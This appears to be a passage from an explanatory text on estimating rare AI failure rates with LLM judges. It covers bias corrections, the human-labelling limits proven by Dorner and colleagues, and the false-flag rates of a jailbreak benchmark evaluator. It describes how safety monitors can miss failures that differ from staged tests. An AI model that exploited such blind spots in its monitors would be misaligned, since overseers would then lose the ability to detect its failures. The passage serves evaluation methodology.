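When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, about 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms. Errors in human labels cause the same problem. If a random 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect overseer will appear to make about 1,500 mistakes in 30,000 tests.

Solving the equation for p gives the correction

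p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f),

which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. The developer first has to estimate m and f on a calibration set that people have also labelled. If the judge labels n test cases, and the calibration set has B bad and G good cases, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

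[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/G + p² m(1 − m)/B ] / (1 − m − f)².

The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and approaches zero as the judge approaches guessing. When m = f = 25%, dividing by it multiplies the variance by 4. Randomly flipping 25% of training labels multiplies the number needed by the same factor.

Judge labels are cheap, but a larger n shrinks only the first term, and for rare failures the second term limits precision. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, m and f are still 5% and 1%, and the developer wants a standard error of half the true rate. Even with unlimited judge labels, G has to be about 4.5 million. Without the judge, people could get the same precision by labelling 40,000 random cases.

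Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge with human labels gives a more precise estimate than using the same labels directly on the test. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time on both good and bad cases, the correction helps only if the failure rate is between 17% and 83%. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the range is about 1% to 99%. For rare failures, the judge's false-flag rate therefore has to be below the failure rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough at any failure rate, though the strongest came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

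The correction is useful for rare failures because it remains valid when the calibration set contains a much larger share of failures than the test set, provided that m and f are the same in both. A developer can therefore fill the calibration set with known failures. Lee and colleagues show that several other methods become biased in this situation.

Small calibration sets can still leave f very uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs taken from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The classifier wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%, but a 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate fell below 3.2%. In a safety test, such a zero would not show that failures were absent.

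Feng and colleagues turn the correction into a test of whether the true failure rate is below a threshold α. The developer compares the observed rate with f + (1 − m − f)α minus a margin for the uncertainty in all the estimates. Their main simulation uses 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a threshold of 25%. They caution that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest using exact binomial bounds instead. With no observed failures and perfect labels, the exact one-sided bound is the rule of three.

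### An evaluator that flags 38% of safe responses

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, used several language models together to judge whether responses to jailbreak prompts were unsafe. Compared with human labels, the evaluator missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They had tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to raise the number of false flags.

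If these rates applied everywhere, a system with a true unsafe rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of

0.01 × 0.836 + 0.99 × 0.379 = 38.4%,

and a perfectly safe system would appear to have one of 37.9%. Estimating the 1% to within a standard error of half a point would take about 45,000 human-labelled safe responses to measure f, compared with about 400 human labels on random responses without the evaluator.

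This calculation is only an illustration, because the evaluator's error rates can't have been the same across the whole benchmark. The benchmark's overall unsafe rates were 11.1% for ordinary prompts and 18.7% for jailbreak prompts. Both are below 37.9%, the share of safe responses the evaluator wrongly flagged in the human-labelled set, so the correction would give negative rates. The evaluator must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark. Nine people labelled the first 40 of the human-labelled set's 859 responses and a single reviewer labelled the rest, so some of the evaluator's apparent errors may be the reviewer's.

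Maple and colleagues say that the absolute rates are imprecise but consider the evaluator stable enough for relative grades. The same evaluator judges every system, and the grades compare each system with a fixed reference, which should cancel part of the shared error. They add that the error may vary between systems, attacks and types of harm, in which case it won't fully cancel.

If the evaluator had the same error rates on every system, its results would preserve the order of the systems but not the ratios between their unsafe rates. With the evaluator's measured error rates, true unsafe rates of 1% and 10% would appear as 38.4% and 42.5%, so the second would look only about a tenth higher than the first instead of ten times as high. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 42.1% of the safer system's good responses instead of 37.9%, the safer system would appear slightly worse.

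*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of error rates to correct several models' scores can bias comparisons between them if the judge's accuracy differs from model to model. The bias can be severe when 1 − m − f is small. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) finds that a fixed judge's errors can also change between successive versions of an AI agent. Combining judges cancelled opposite tendencies on one benchmark but did not eliminate the problem on another. The paper recommends using judges for cheap screening and collecting new human or other reference labels on both the old and new versions before an important release.

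### How many human labels a model judge can save

More output from a judge can't fully replace human labels. Xu and colleagues studied judges that compare two answers and may favour elaborate ones. As with the defaults in Xing's model, choices alone can't separate this preference from real quality, so 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about the bias. Showing the judge the same content in short and elaborate versions revealed it, but this works only when the developer can vary the feature the judge may favour while keeping quality fixed.

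With some human labels, a judge can help, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much. They consider methods that combine many judge verdicts with a random sample of human labels and are correct on average. One such method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average verdict and adjusts it by the judge's average error on the human-labelled cases. With the best weighting and unlimited judge verdicts, the variance is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. No unbiased method can do better, so a judge can reduce the number of human labels by at most a factor of

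1 / (1 − ρ²).

The paper's main theorem covers judges that are right at least half the time but no more often than the system under test succeeds. For these judges, ρ² is at most 1/2, so using them can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

When failures and flags are both rare, ρ² is roughly the share of failures that the judge flags multiplied by the share of its flags that are real failures. If the judge's misses and false alarms together at least equal the number of failures, it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches failures. At most half of its flags are then real, so ρ² is at most about 1/2.

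The condition is easily met when failures are rare. If a system fails once in 10,000 cases, the theorem applies even to a judge that is right 99.9% of the time. A judge that passed every case would be right 99.99% of the time but would save no labels.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Using the judge's confidence instead raised it somewhat, but it stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the system under test.

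The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, the factor for prediction-powered inference is at most 2/ε, so a judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could save up to 95% of the labels. Later evidence suggests smaller savings for comparing two versions of a system. On two of the benchmarks in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the typical gain in effective sample size was about half as large for comparing two versions as for measuring one, and on a third it was smaller still. The versions mostly succeeded on the same tasks, so the comparison depended on the few where they differed.

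A smaller variance also doesn't guarantee a low failure rate. Suppose people and the judge agree on all of 2,000 random cases. By the rule of three, the judge could still be missing failures in up to 0.15% of cases, which is 15 times a target of 1 in 10,000. Lowering that bound to the target again takes 30,000 random human labels.

A developer can use far fewer labels by assuming that the judge catches real failures as reliably as staged ones. Suppose the judge catches all of 300 staged failures, so m is below 1%. It then reads 30,000 random cases. With f = 1%, it flags about 300, and people check only those. If none is a real failure, the true failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, after about 600 human checks. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because people no longer label a random sample and m comes from a separate test. But if the judge misses 90% of real failures because they differ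 from the staged ones, the same result is compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. People wouldn't discover this from the 600 checks, because they don't look at the cases the judge passed.
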